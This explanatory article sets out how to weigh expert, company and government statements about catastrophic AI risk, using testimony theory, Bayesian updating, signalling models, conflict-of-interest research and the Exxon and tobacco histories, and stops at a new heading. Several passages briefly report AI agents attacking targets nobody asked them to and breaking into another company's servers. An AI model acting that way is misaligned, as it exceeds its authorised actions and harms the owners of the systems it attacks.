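# Expert and government opinion on AI risk as evidence

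## What it means to treat an opinion as evidence

People who build, study and govern artificial intelligence (AI) disagree in public about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. President Donald Trump replied that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", as reported in the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026). Commentators asked what each side stood to gain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) said that Trump had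 come to see the AI boom as his own.

### Why opinion counts at all

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, as insurers do when they price cover for house fires. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind defined above, but models are changing so fast that a few years without one is a poor guide to the next few. Warnings are much older than the AI industry, and the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Forecasters therefore have many predictions but no outcomes to score them against. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) gave "No one knows" as its answer to how reasonable the fears are today.

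Companies also have relevant information that outsiders lack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. One of them, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported, was "even more capable" than OpenAI's newest release and still in internal testing, so no outsider could have examined it beforehand. Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, employee-level access to the training process as well as finished models. This proposal makes sense only if the public record leaves out a good deal. An insider's opinion may therefore reflect evidence that readers cannot inspect, which makes it useful but hard to check.

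Philosophers call a statement used in this way testimony, and they disagree about when it justifies belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists say a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while their opponents say a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. This dispute matters less than usual for AI risk because company heads and a president contradict each other. Each statement is a reason to doubt the other, so both camps would require positive reasons for believing either one.

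In a related dispute about experts, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces the hearer's own reasons, while her critics hold that it is one strong reason to add to the rest. A forecaster facing authorities who disagree has little choice but to take the critics' view.

### Who speaks, and what each can see

Company leaders have the widest view because they know how unreleased models perform, what they expect of the next one and how much they spend on safety. In *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, the research group AI Impacts gives three reasons to listen to developers: they often understand the technology best, they may have better access to the state of the art, and they often make the decisions that drive the industry. Because of that influence, a leader who predicts a reckless race is partly predicting his own conduct. AI Impacts also expects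 strong selection bias in any collection of quotations, both in whom people quote and in which statements they choose.

Staff see less of a company's strategy than its leaders do, but more of its models. A researcher who runs the tests may know that a result was worse than the published summary suggests, and hears what colleagues think in private. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (quoted in Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). His statement is strong evidence of what his colleagues believe, but weaker evidence about whether those beliefs are true.

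Academic researchers know the methods and don't need a company's permission to speak, but they rarely see unreleased models. Their opinions are mainly useful for comparison with those of company insiders. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, so the companies' interests cannot explain the worry. If they are, inside access probably doesn't explain it either.

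Forecasters, who make numerical predictions that are later scored, have no special access either. They do have a track record and the habit of asking how often confident predictions fail. But their records come from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody yet knows how well that skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

Politicians know what governments intend to do, and some receive secret intelligence, so their opinions are better evidence about how states behave than about how AI models behave. They also disagree with each other. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, within a single week, the president said he had no concerns about extinction while US lawmakers and the European Union called for limits.

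Official technical bodies, such as government institutes that test AI models, can compare several companies' systems and sometimes see them before release. They speak as groups, so a statement may not express what any member believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a United Nations commission on population with 47 members. Its researchers divided up the work, so no member believed, or had evidence for, some of the report's combined claims until the report came out. It is more useful to ask how an official body gathered its evidence, whether members could dissent and who edited the text.

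### From statement to belief, and from belief to fact

Two quantities fix how far a statement should move a reader. The prior is the probability the reader gives to a claim before counting the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

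Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If a speaker would be equally likely to make a statement whether or not the claim is true, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however alarming it is.

To estimate the ratio, it helps to split the inference into two steps, as lawyers do with hearsay. *Triangulating Hearsay* (Tribe, 1974) draws these steps as two sides of a triangle. The first step goes from what a person said or did to what they believed, and the second goes from that belief to the fact it concerns. The first can fail if the person was ambiguous or insincere, and the second if they misperceived or misremembered the fact.

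Tribe gave the example of James Schlesinger, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1971 Schlesinger told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site of a nuclear test in Alaska. The trip is only indirect evidence that the test was safe, because it first has to be taken as a sign that Schlesinger believed it was. He apparently wanted to calm public fears, so he may have gone without being fully convinced. He may also have been convinced but mistaken.

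In these terms, sincerity is how well a speaker's statements track their beliefs, and competence is how well those beliefs track the truth. Competence needs a different test for AI risk, because Tribe's witnesses had usually perceived something, whereas nobody has perceived a future catastrophe. Here it means reasoning well from present evidence, which is harder to establish.

In September 2026, critics gave different reasons to discount insiders' warnings. Trump's adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested, as Basu reported, that the alarm was insincere, a coordinated "psyop". Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepted that insiders mean what they say but denied that this is a reason to believe them. He argued that they belong to a close-knit community, the Rationalists, whose members have talked themselves into the same extreme conclusions. If he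 is right, they would be equally frightened whether or not AI was dangerous, and their warnings would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Karpf supports this mostly by likening the community to a cult, and he offers no evidence about how insiders' views respond to new results, so his account is a possibility to allow for but is far from established.

Some defences of the company heads also address only their sincerity. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, urges readers to believe them when they say their motives are altruistic, but an altruist can be wrong about how likely the harm is. Alexander traces Amodei's concern to a debate in October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but it also shows that his concern did not begin with anything he saw inside either company.

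Invented numbers show how the two legs combine. Suppose a speaker comes to believe that the risk is high with probability 0.7 if it really is high, and with probability 0.35 if it is low. If the speaker warns exactly when he believes, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.35 = 2. Now suppose instead that he warns with probability 0.9 when he believes in high risk and with probability 0.6 when he does not, perhaps because warnings bring attention. The chance of hearing a warning becomes

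- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 if the risk is high
- 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.705 if the risk is low

and the ratio falls to about 1.15. The table adds two variants and applies each ratio to a reader who began with a 10% probability that the risk is high.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if risk is high | Chance of a warning if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
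| Warns exactly when he believes | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 18.2% |
| Warns with probability 0.9 if he believes, 0.6 if not | 0.81 | 0.705 | 1.15 | 11.3% |
| Warns half the time if he believes, never if not | 0.35 | 0.175 | 2.00 | 18.2% |
| Always sincere, but believes with probability 0.7 either way | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 10.0% |

A warning from the timid speaker in the third row is worth as much as one from the frank speaker in the first. Warnings are weaker evidence when people give them without believing them. Competence also limits their value, because however honest this speaker is, the ratio for a warning cannot exceed 2. Silence is evidence too, and when someone warns as easily as the speaker in the second row, it moves the reader further than a warning does. If that speaker says nothing, the ratio is 0.19 / 0.295, or about 0.64, and the 10% falls to 6.7%.

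The 10% in this example is the probability that the risk is high, not the probability of catastrophe. If "high" meant a 20% chance of catastrophe and "low" meant 1%, the reader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would start at 2.9%. The fully sincere warning would raise it to 4.5%, and the diluted one to 3.2%.

A reader cannot look these inputs up, so must judge them indirectly. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five things a novice can examine without becoming an expert: the arguments the rivals give, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Interests are mainly evidence about sincerity, though they can also distort what an expert believes. Credentials and track records are evidence about competence.

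### Four questions in one quotation

Ambiguity, the other fault on Tribe's first leg, is a serious problem in this debate because a remark about "AI risk" may concern any of four questions: how fast capabilities will grow, how likely a catastrophe is, whether current models are safe, and which policy is right.

Amodei covers all four in one essay. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. On current models, he describes OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As policy, he proposes embedding evaluators in each company, then agreeing limits among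 companies in democracies, then seeking a global arrangement. Damage on the scale he describes would be a disaster, but it falls short of mass death, extinction or permanent loss of control, so a headline saying that he expects catastrophe within a year would misreport him. He says only that the harm would grow from there if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

An expert's competence varies from one question to the next. The head of an AI company is well placed to judge the pace of progress and the faults of current models, but nobody has a record of being right about catastrophe. The choice of policy depends on law, rival states and values, and running an AI laboratory gives no special authority on these.

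An answer to one question also doesn't reveal the answer to another. In a 2017 interview quoted by AI Impacts, Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why a human-level AI could not destroy humanity. He nevertheless thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said in 2018 that the chance of losing control of AI any time soon was "pretty low", and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause. He may have changed his mind or signed for other reasons, and we can't tell which from the signature alone. Trump argues that restrictions would help China, but a person could believe that and still think the risk is substantial, so opposition to regulation is weak evidence of a low estimate of the risk.

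*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Any single estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore includes a guess about policy. Someone who expects strict testing might say 2% and someone who expects an unrestrained race might say 20%, even if they agree on every fact about the models. A forecaster comparing the two estimates needs to know which future each person had in mind. This also makes warnings hard to score afterwards, because heeding a warning lowers the risk it describes.

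## How incentives change what a statement shows

A speaker who wants something from an audience may say whatever helps get it, so incentives first affect what a statement shows about the speaker's beliefs. Economists have worked out how much a listener can still learn, which depends on whether the speaker can lie freely, must give something up to send the message, or can prove that it is true.

### Cheap talk

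Most public statements about AI risk are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who doesn't know it but whose action affects them both. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the quantity lies in. The more the two sides' interests differ, the less precise the report is.

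In a simple version, an adviser knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 100, while an official thinks every value is equally likely. The official wants rules whose strictness matches the danger, and the adviser always wants them 10 points stricter. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual rules and the ones they want. The adviser cannot credibly report an exact number. If the official believed the reports, an adviser who knew the danger was 40 would report 50, and once the official learned to subtract 10, the adviser would report 60.

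At most two vague messages are credible, "below 30" and "above 30". The official responds to them with rules at 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An adviser who knows that the danger is exactly 30 wants rules at 40, which is 25 points from either, and so has no reason to prefer one message. At any lower danger the adviser prefers the low message, and at any higher danger the high one, so the official can believe both. Because this adviser leans towards strictness, the low message is more informative. It narrows the danger to a span of 30 points, while the high message leaves a span of 70. If the adviser wanted only 5 extra points, the official could believe three messages, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If the adviser wanted 25 extra points or more, the official would learn nothing.

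According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on cheap talk, a sender can reveal everything if the sender and receiver want the same thing, but can convey nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

In the model, speakers are selfish and there is no penalty for lying. But people who dislike lying or expect to be caught have a reason not to lie, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats penalty-free lying and the inability to lie as two ends of a continuum. The listener in the model also knows what the speaker wants. Listeners often don't know this when the subject is AI, because the head of an AI company might gain from alarm in one way and lose from it in another.

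### Costly signals

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when the money or effort needed to send a message makes it believable. An employer can't observe ability, and every applicant would claim to have it. Schooling can separate the applicants even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as it is harder for the less able. Suppose that an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and any other worker is worth 1, and that a year of schooling costs the able worker 0.5 and the other 1. If employers pay 2 to people with 18 months of schooling and 1 to everyone else, an able worker enrols, because the schooling costs 0.75 and raises pay by 1. The other worker doesn't, because it would cost 1.5. The employer would learn nothing from a requirement of nine months, because both would enrol, or from one of more than two years, because neither would.

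A sacrifice is evidence of a belief or trait only if it would be greater, on balance, for people who lack that belief or trait. James Schlesinger's trip to the nuclear test site with his family meets this condition, since he was risking little in his own mind if he thought the test was safe and a great deal if he didn't. Someone who resigns from an AI company over safety gives up the same salary whether or not they believe in the danger, but the resignation is still informative because a believer gets something in return, such as a clear conscience, that a non-believer would not. It is weaker evidence if the person had a better job waiting or was already too rich to miss the money.

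### Silence from someone who could prove good news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied speakers who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that whatever a salesman leaves out is unfavourable to his product.

Suppose companies run a safety test with results from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), all equally likely. If no company published, readers would assume the average, 5.5, so every company with a 6 or better would gain by publishing. Readers would then take silence to mean a result from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. Companies with a 3 would publish next for the same reason, then those with a 2, until only companies with the worst result had any reason to stay silent.

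This argument fails if readers aren't sure that the speaker has the evidence. If they think there is an even chance that a company never ran the test, companies with results from 1 to 4 do better by staying silent, because readers will rate a silent company at about 4.6. The argument also fails if publishing does too much harm, as it can when a detailed result would help attackers. Adding speakers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when speakers lose something by disclosing, each may disclose less if others are present, which can leave the listener worse off.

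When everyone knows that an AI company ran a standard test, its silence about the result is informative, but its silence about the chance of catastrophe is not, because nobody could prove that the chance is low.

### Statements for and against interest

Readers rarely know enough to solve a model of this kind, but they can still ask how often a given person would make a statement if they believed it, and how often if they didn't.

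Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that each of two speakers privately believes the risk is high. The first speaker gains from warning, and has a 90% chance of warning if he believes the risk is high and an 80% chance if he doesn't. The second gains from denial, and has a 30% chance of warning if he believes the risk is high and a 5% chance if he doesn't. If either speaker doesn't warn, he tells the public that the risk is low.

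| Speaker | Statement | Chance if he believes the risk is high | Chance if he does not | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from warning | Warning | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Gains from warning | Reassurance | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Gains from denial | Warning | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 86% |
| Gains from denial | Denial | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, and stronger evidence when he has a motive to say the opposite. The speaker who gains from warning warns 85% of the time, so a listener learns little from his warning. The speaker who gains from denial warns only 17.5% of the time, and he is six times as likely to warn when he believes the risk is high as when he does not. His warning is a statement against interest, which is a statement that harms the speaker's own position if people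 believe it.

All this depends on the listener judging the speaker's motive correctly. A listener who hears a warning and thinks the speaker equally likely to be of either type should move only to about 59%. Speaking against one's apparent interest can also benefit the speaker. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, cites research in which managers who announced bad news about future earnings seemed more credible afterwards, at least for a while. A speaker who knows this might admit to a danger to win trust on other matters.

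The percentages in the table also measure only what the speaker believes, not the risk itself. Suppose he is as competent as the frank speaker in the earlier example, whose warning had a likelihood ratio of 2. If he gains from denial, his warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for the risk, and a reader who began at 10% would move to about 15%. If he gains from warning, the same reader would move only to 10.4%.

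### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Critics often conclude that a claim is false because the speaker profits from making it. This is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. If a motive makes a speaker equally likely to give a warning whether or not he believes it, the warning shouldn't change the listener's estimate of the risk. It should lower that estimate only if the speaker is more likely to give the warning when he doesn't believe it, and a desire for money doesn't normally have that effect. Evidence that a company profits from alarm therefore gives readers a reason to ignore its warnings, but they need other evidence to conclude that the risk is low. If readers can check an argument themselves, they can judge it without regard to who made it, although a motive may explain why they heard that argument and not another.

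Interests can also distort what people honestly believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions one would like to be true. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that most conflicted doctors don't knowingly put their pay ahead of the patient. The doctors ask what is best for the patient, find the answer unclear, and settle on the treatment that also pays them. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, concludes from the empirical evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so expertise may offer little protection. The risk from AI is at least as unclear as most medical decisions, so the head of an AI company could be sincere and still have a biased view of it.

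In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) measured how much readers discount for such bias. They gave economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of research findings, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how much it changed their trust. Trust fell by 28% on average. The full discount is larger, since readers presumably suspected some conflicts from the start. Barrios and colleagues estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less than an otherwise identical one.

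A $10,000 consulting fee cut readers' trust by 37%, and $1 million cut it by only 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this small difference fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results. But the survey mainly measures what readers suspect, which may differ from how biased the research is. Control over the evidence mattered more than the amount of money. When a company supplied the data and kept a right to review the paper, trust fell by 52%, and when it waived that right, trust rose by 12%. The same concern applies to outside evaluators of AI models if the company that gives them access can also edit what they publish.

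### Whether it helps to know the motive

Disclosure would solve most of the problem if listeners could correct for a motive once they knew of it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether they can in an experiment with 147 students. Some estimated the value of six jars of coins, and the rest advised them. Advisors could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value.

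In one group, the advisors also earned more when the estimates were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimates were too high, and in one of these the estimator could read about this incentive in a line of large bold type under the advice.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
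| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4 but widened the gap between suggestion and estimate by only about $2.50. Estimators who knew about the conflict made larger errors than those who didn't. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel free to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

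The results for advisors are stronger than those for estimators, whose increase in discounting was not statistically significant and whose fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, whose true average was $18.16, so an inflated suggestion could be closer to the true value than an honest one. Cain describes a second experiment, with 261 participants, that avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four local houses. Advisors suggested about $204,000 on average when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and $255,000 when the conflict was disclosed.

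The coin experiment also gives weak evidence that some advisors with a conflict of interest began to believe their own advice. Advisors also gave private estimates, and earned a bonus if these were accurate. The private estimates averaged $15.62 among advisors without a conflict and almost $17 among those with one, although the difference could be due to chance.

In some later experiments, disclosure reduced bias because listeners could learn how good the advice had been, punish a bad advisor, or appeal to a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these designs made it unrealistically easy to tell when an advisor was lying. In one, advisors knew the true value to within a very narrow range, so listeners could later see that a figure outside it had been a lie. It is much harder to show that someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% or 20% is lying,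 so public debate about AI is more like the original experiment. *Nothing to Declare* reports three more experiments, in which disclosure helped when advisors could avoid the conflict of interest altogether. An academic can do that by turning down a company's money, but a company's founder can't easily give up a stake in its success.

How people learn of a conflict of interest also affects whether they follow the advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which advisors earned a reward if listeners chose the worse of two lotteries. The share of listeners who followed the advice rose from 52% when advisors didn't mention the reward to 81% when they disclosed it. Listeners trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but followed it because refusing felt awkward. In another experiment, 84% followed the advice when the advisor disclosed the conflict, compared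 with 52% when a third party did. People who read a chief executive's remarks in a newspaper don't feel this pressure, though a politician meeting the same executive might.

Disclosing a bias can also make a speaker seem more expert. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of a surgeon discussing prostate cancer treatments. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he did not. An AI developer who admits to being too close to the technology may have a similar effect.

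### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

An expert's interests are only one of the five kinds of evidence Goldman lists for choosing between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) casts doubt on whether such evidence reliably leads novices to better judgments. All five kinds are hard to apply to AI risk.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but can see whether one side answers objections and the other doesn't. Goldman treats answering objections as a sign of greater expertise, though an unreliable one, because a practised debater can seem better informed than they are. Calling a warning a hoax or a sceptic corrupt doesn't pass this test, because it doesn't answer the other side's argument. The test works less well when the argument depends on unreleased models, because only one side has seen the evidence.

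Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word, however many of them there are. More generally, a second expert adds weight only if they are more likely to share the first expert's belief when it is true than when it is false. Two independent experts whose opinions each have a likelihood ratio of 2 together raise a 10% probability to about 31%. If one copies the other, the probability rises only to about 18%.

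AI researchers probably fall between these cases, since many have read the same arguments and worked with one another. Goldman allows that someone who hears another expert's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none is partly independent. Agreement from someone who once argued the opposite therefore counts for more than agreement from another member of the same circle, as long as they changed their mind because of evidence and not because of new friendships.

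Degrees and prizes show that established experts approve of someone's work. In AI, they mostly certify skill at building or studying models, and no comparable qualification exists for forecasting catastrophes. Experts may also judge their own field too leniently. When Barrios and colleagues described an antitrust paper whose author had worked as an expert witness, antitrust specialists lost less trust in it than financial economists did. When the paper was about a trading strategy and its author was a financial consultant, financial economists lost less trust than antitrust specialists did.

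Goldman says that a novice with no other basis for choosing should trust an unbiased expert over a biased one. This helps little when both have something at stake, and the philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what a novice should do if every expert may be biased. One answer is to look for what experts with opposing interests agree on. This fails when a whole field shares a bias, such as a habit of overstating its results to win funding, and Goldman considers such a bias more serious because outsiders can hardly see it. AI safety researchers and AI developers both have reasons to think that AI is important, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it seems.

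Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Experts can build a track record in the same way by predicting the pace of AI progress or the results of a safety test. A correct prediction of human extinction could not add to a track record, because nobody would be left to check it. Each year without a catastrophe is also only weak evidence against an estimate of a 5% chance over several decades.

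### Epistemic trespassing

Credentials and track records apply to a particular field, and people often speak outside theirs. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested this and found no such benefit.

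Ballantyne holds that an expert has enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, explaining the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs draws on palaeontology, geology and climatology, among others. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also a hybridized question, because it depends on how models behave, how states and companies compete, how well institutions respond, and how resilient water systems or hospitals are. An engineer who builds AI systems is trespassing on another field when predicting that governments will fail to cooperate, as is a political scientist who predicts that the next generation of models will be harmless.

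Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field has nothing relevant to add, the trespasser's own evidence already settles the matter, or skills from one field carry over to the other. He thinks people can rarely rely on any of them. Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when a submerged target moved to a new depth. But those boys were applying the same principle to a slightly different problem. Running an AI laboratory and forecasting a treaty negotiation have much less in common.

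Taken strictly, this would disqualify everyone from answering the main question, since nobody is expert in all the fields it involves. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can justify themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they also know when and to whom to defer. Ballantyne himself allows experts to make conditional claims, such as "if another field shows this, then that follows". For example, an AI researcher can say how likely a model is to escape control if its developer skips a certain test, and leave it to someone who studies regulation to estimate how likely the developer is to skip it.

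## How industries and governments have spoken about earlier risks

Nobody can yet check predictions of an AI catastrophe against the outcome, but some older disputes about risk are over. In several of them, lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries exposed private files, so historians can compare what people believed, what they told the public and what turned out to be true.

### Companies that knew more than they said

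The oil company Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, was studying global warming by the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) gathered 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists, and extracted 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them. Supran and colleagues compared each projection with recorded temperatures up to 2019, and counted it as accurate if the difference between the two trends fell within the statistical uncertainty.

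Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. When the researchers treated each graph or table as a single projection, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in 18 models by academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists also expected the human effect on the climate to become detectable by about 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the science, announced in 1995 that it had detected the effect.

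Exxon's leaders publicly cast doubt on climate projections like the company's own. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that such projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models "simply are not that good". An Exxon projection from 1982 had put the difference at 1.3°C. A 1988 internal memo set out the public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

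This is strong evidence that the company's public statements departed from the best knowledge inside the company. It is weaker evidence that Raymond or Tillerson lied, because other people wrote the memos and an executive can disbelieve his own scientists. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers have a stake in the matter, having given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell off shares in them. That matters little for the temperature comparison, which anyone can repeat, but it could have affected which public statements they chose to quote.

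Exxon's scientists knew roughly as much about climate change as academics did, and published some of their projections in journals. A reader in 1990 could therefore have ignored the company and listened to independent climate scientists, but readers can't rely on independent scientists in the same way for an unreleased AI model.

Tobacco companies contradicted their own researchers more directly. In January 1954, most of the large American cigarette makers said in newspaper advertisements that they believed their products were not injurious to health. That same year, someone at Liggett, another cigarette maker, wrote privately that it would be progress to "eliminate or reduce the carcinogenic agent in smoke". The US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, settled the main scientific question in January 1964. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts that a ten-member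 committee had spent 14 months on the evidence and concluded that smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men". The same centre's *Smoking Does Cause Cancer* reports that industry-funded scientists told Congress the link was merely statistical, while the companies' own researchers privately accepted that smoking caused the disease.

Cigarette makers had a reason to deny that smoking was harmful, because millions of their customers were already ill and any admission would have helped them sue. AI companies mostly lack this reason. A company that warns of a future AI catastrophe doesn't admit to any past injury, so the warning exposes it to less legal liability. A closer parallel to the cigarette makers' denials is what an AI company says about harm its models have already done.

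Supran and colleagues cite documents showing that others besides Exxon knew of possible warming, including the main US oil trade association by the 1950s, the coal industry by the 1960s, and Ford and General Motors by the 1970s. None of them is known for having warned its customers. By contrast, AI companies that say their product might kill everyone appear to be speaking against their own interest.

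### How much sponsorship changes research

Famous scandals show how bad distortion can get, but medical research gives a better measure of its usual size because thousands of trials declare who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

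| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |

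Cochrane found no difference between the sponsored studies and the others on most standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The distortion presumably comes from choices these checks don't cover, such as comparing a drug with a weak rival.

A hypothetical example shows how a gap of this size affects the evidence. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials favour 80% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't, or 55% overall. Suppose also that sponsorship turns a third of unfavourable results into favourable ones, whether or not the drug works. Sponsored trials would then favour 70% of drugs, 1.27 times as many. A favourable result from an independent trial would have a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7, and would raise a reader's confidence that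 the drug works from 50% to 73%. A favourable result from a sponsored trial would have a ratio of about 1.6 and raise it to 62%. An unfavourable result from either kind of trial would lower it from 50% to 22%.

On these assumptions, a reader should discount a sponsor's good news by a fair amount, but not dismiss it, and should give full weight to its bad news. AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, so the same rule is a sensible starting point for reading them. The third row of the table also suggests reading the results before the company's summary.

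This evidence is weakest on harms, which matter most for the comparison with AI risk. Most of it concerns whether a treatment works, while the finding on harms rests on four papers and is compatible with a large bias in either direction. Sponsored trials may also have better results partly because companies choose to test their most promising drugs. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These high figures probably reflect which trials become highly cited as well as who funded them.

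### Beef and the British government

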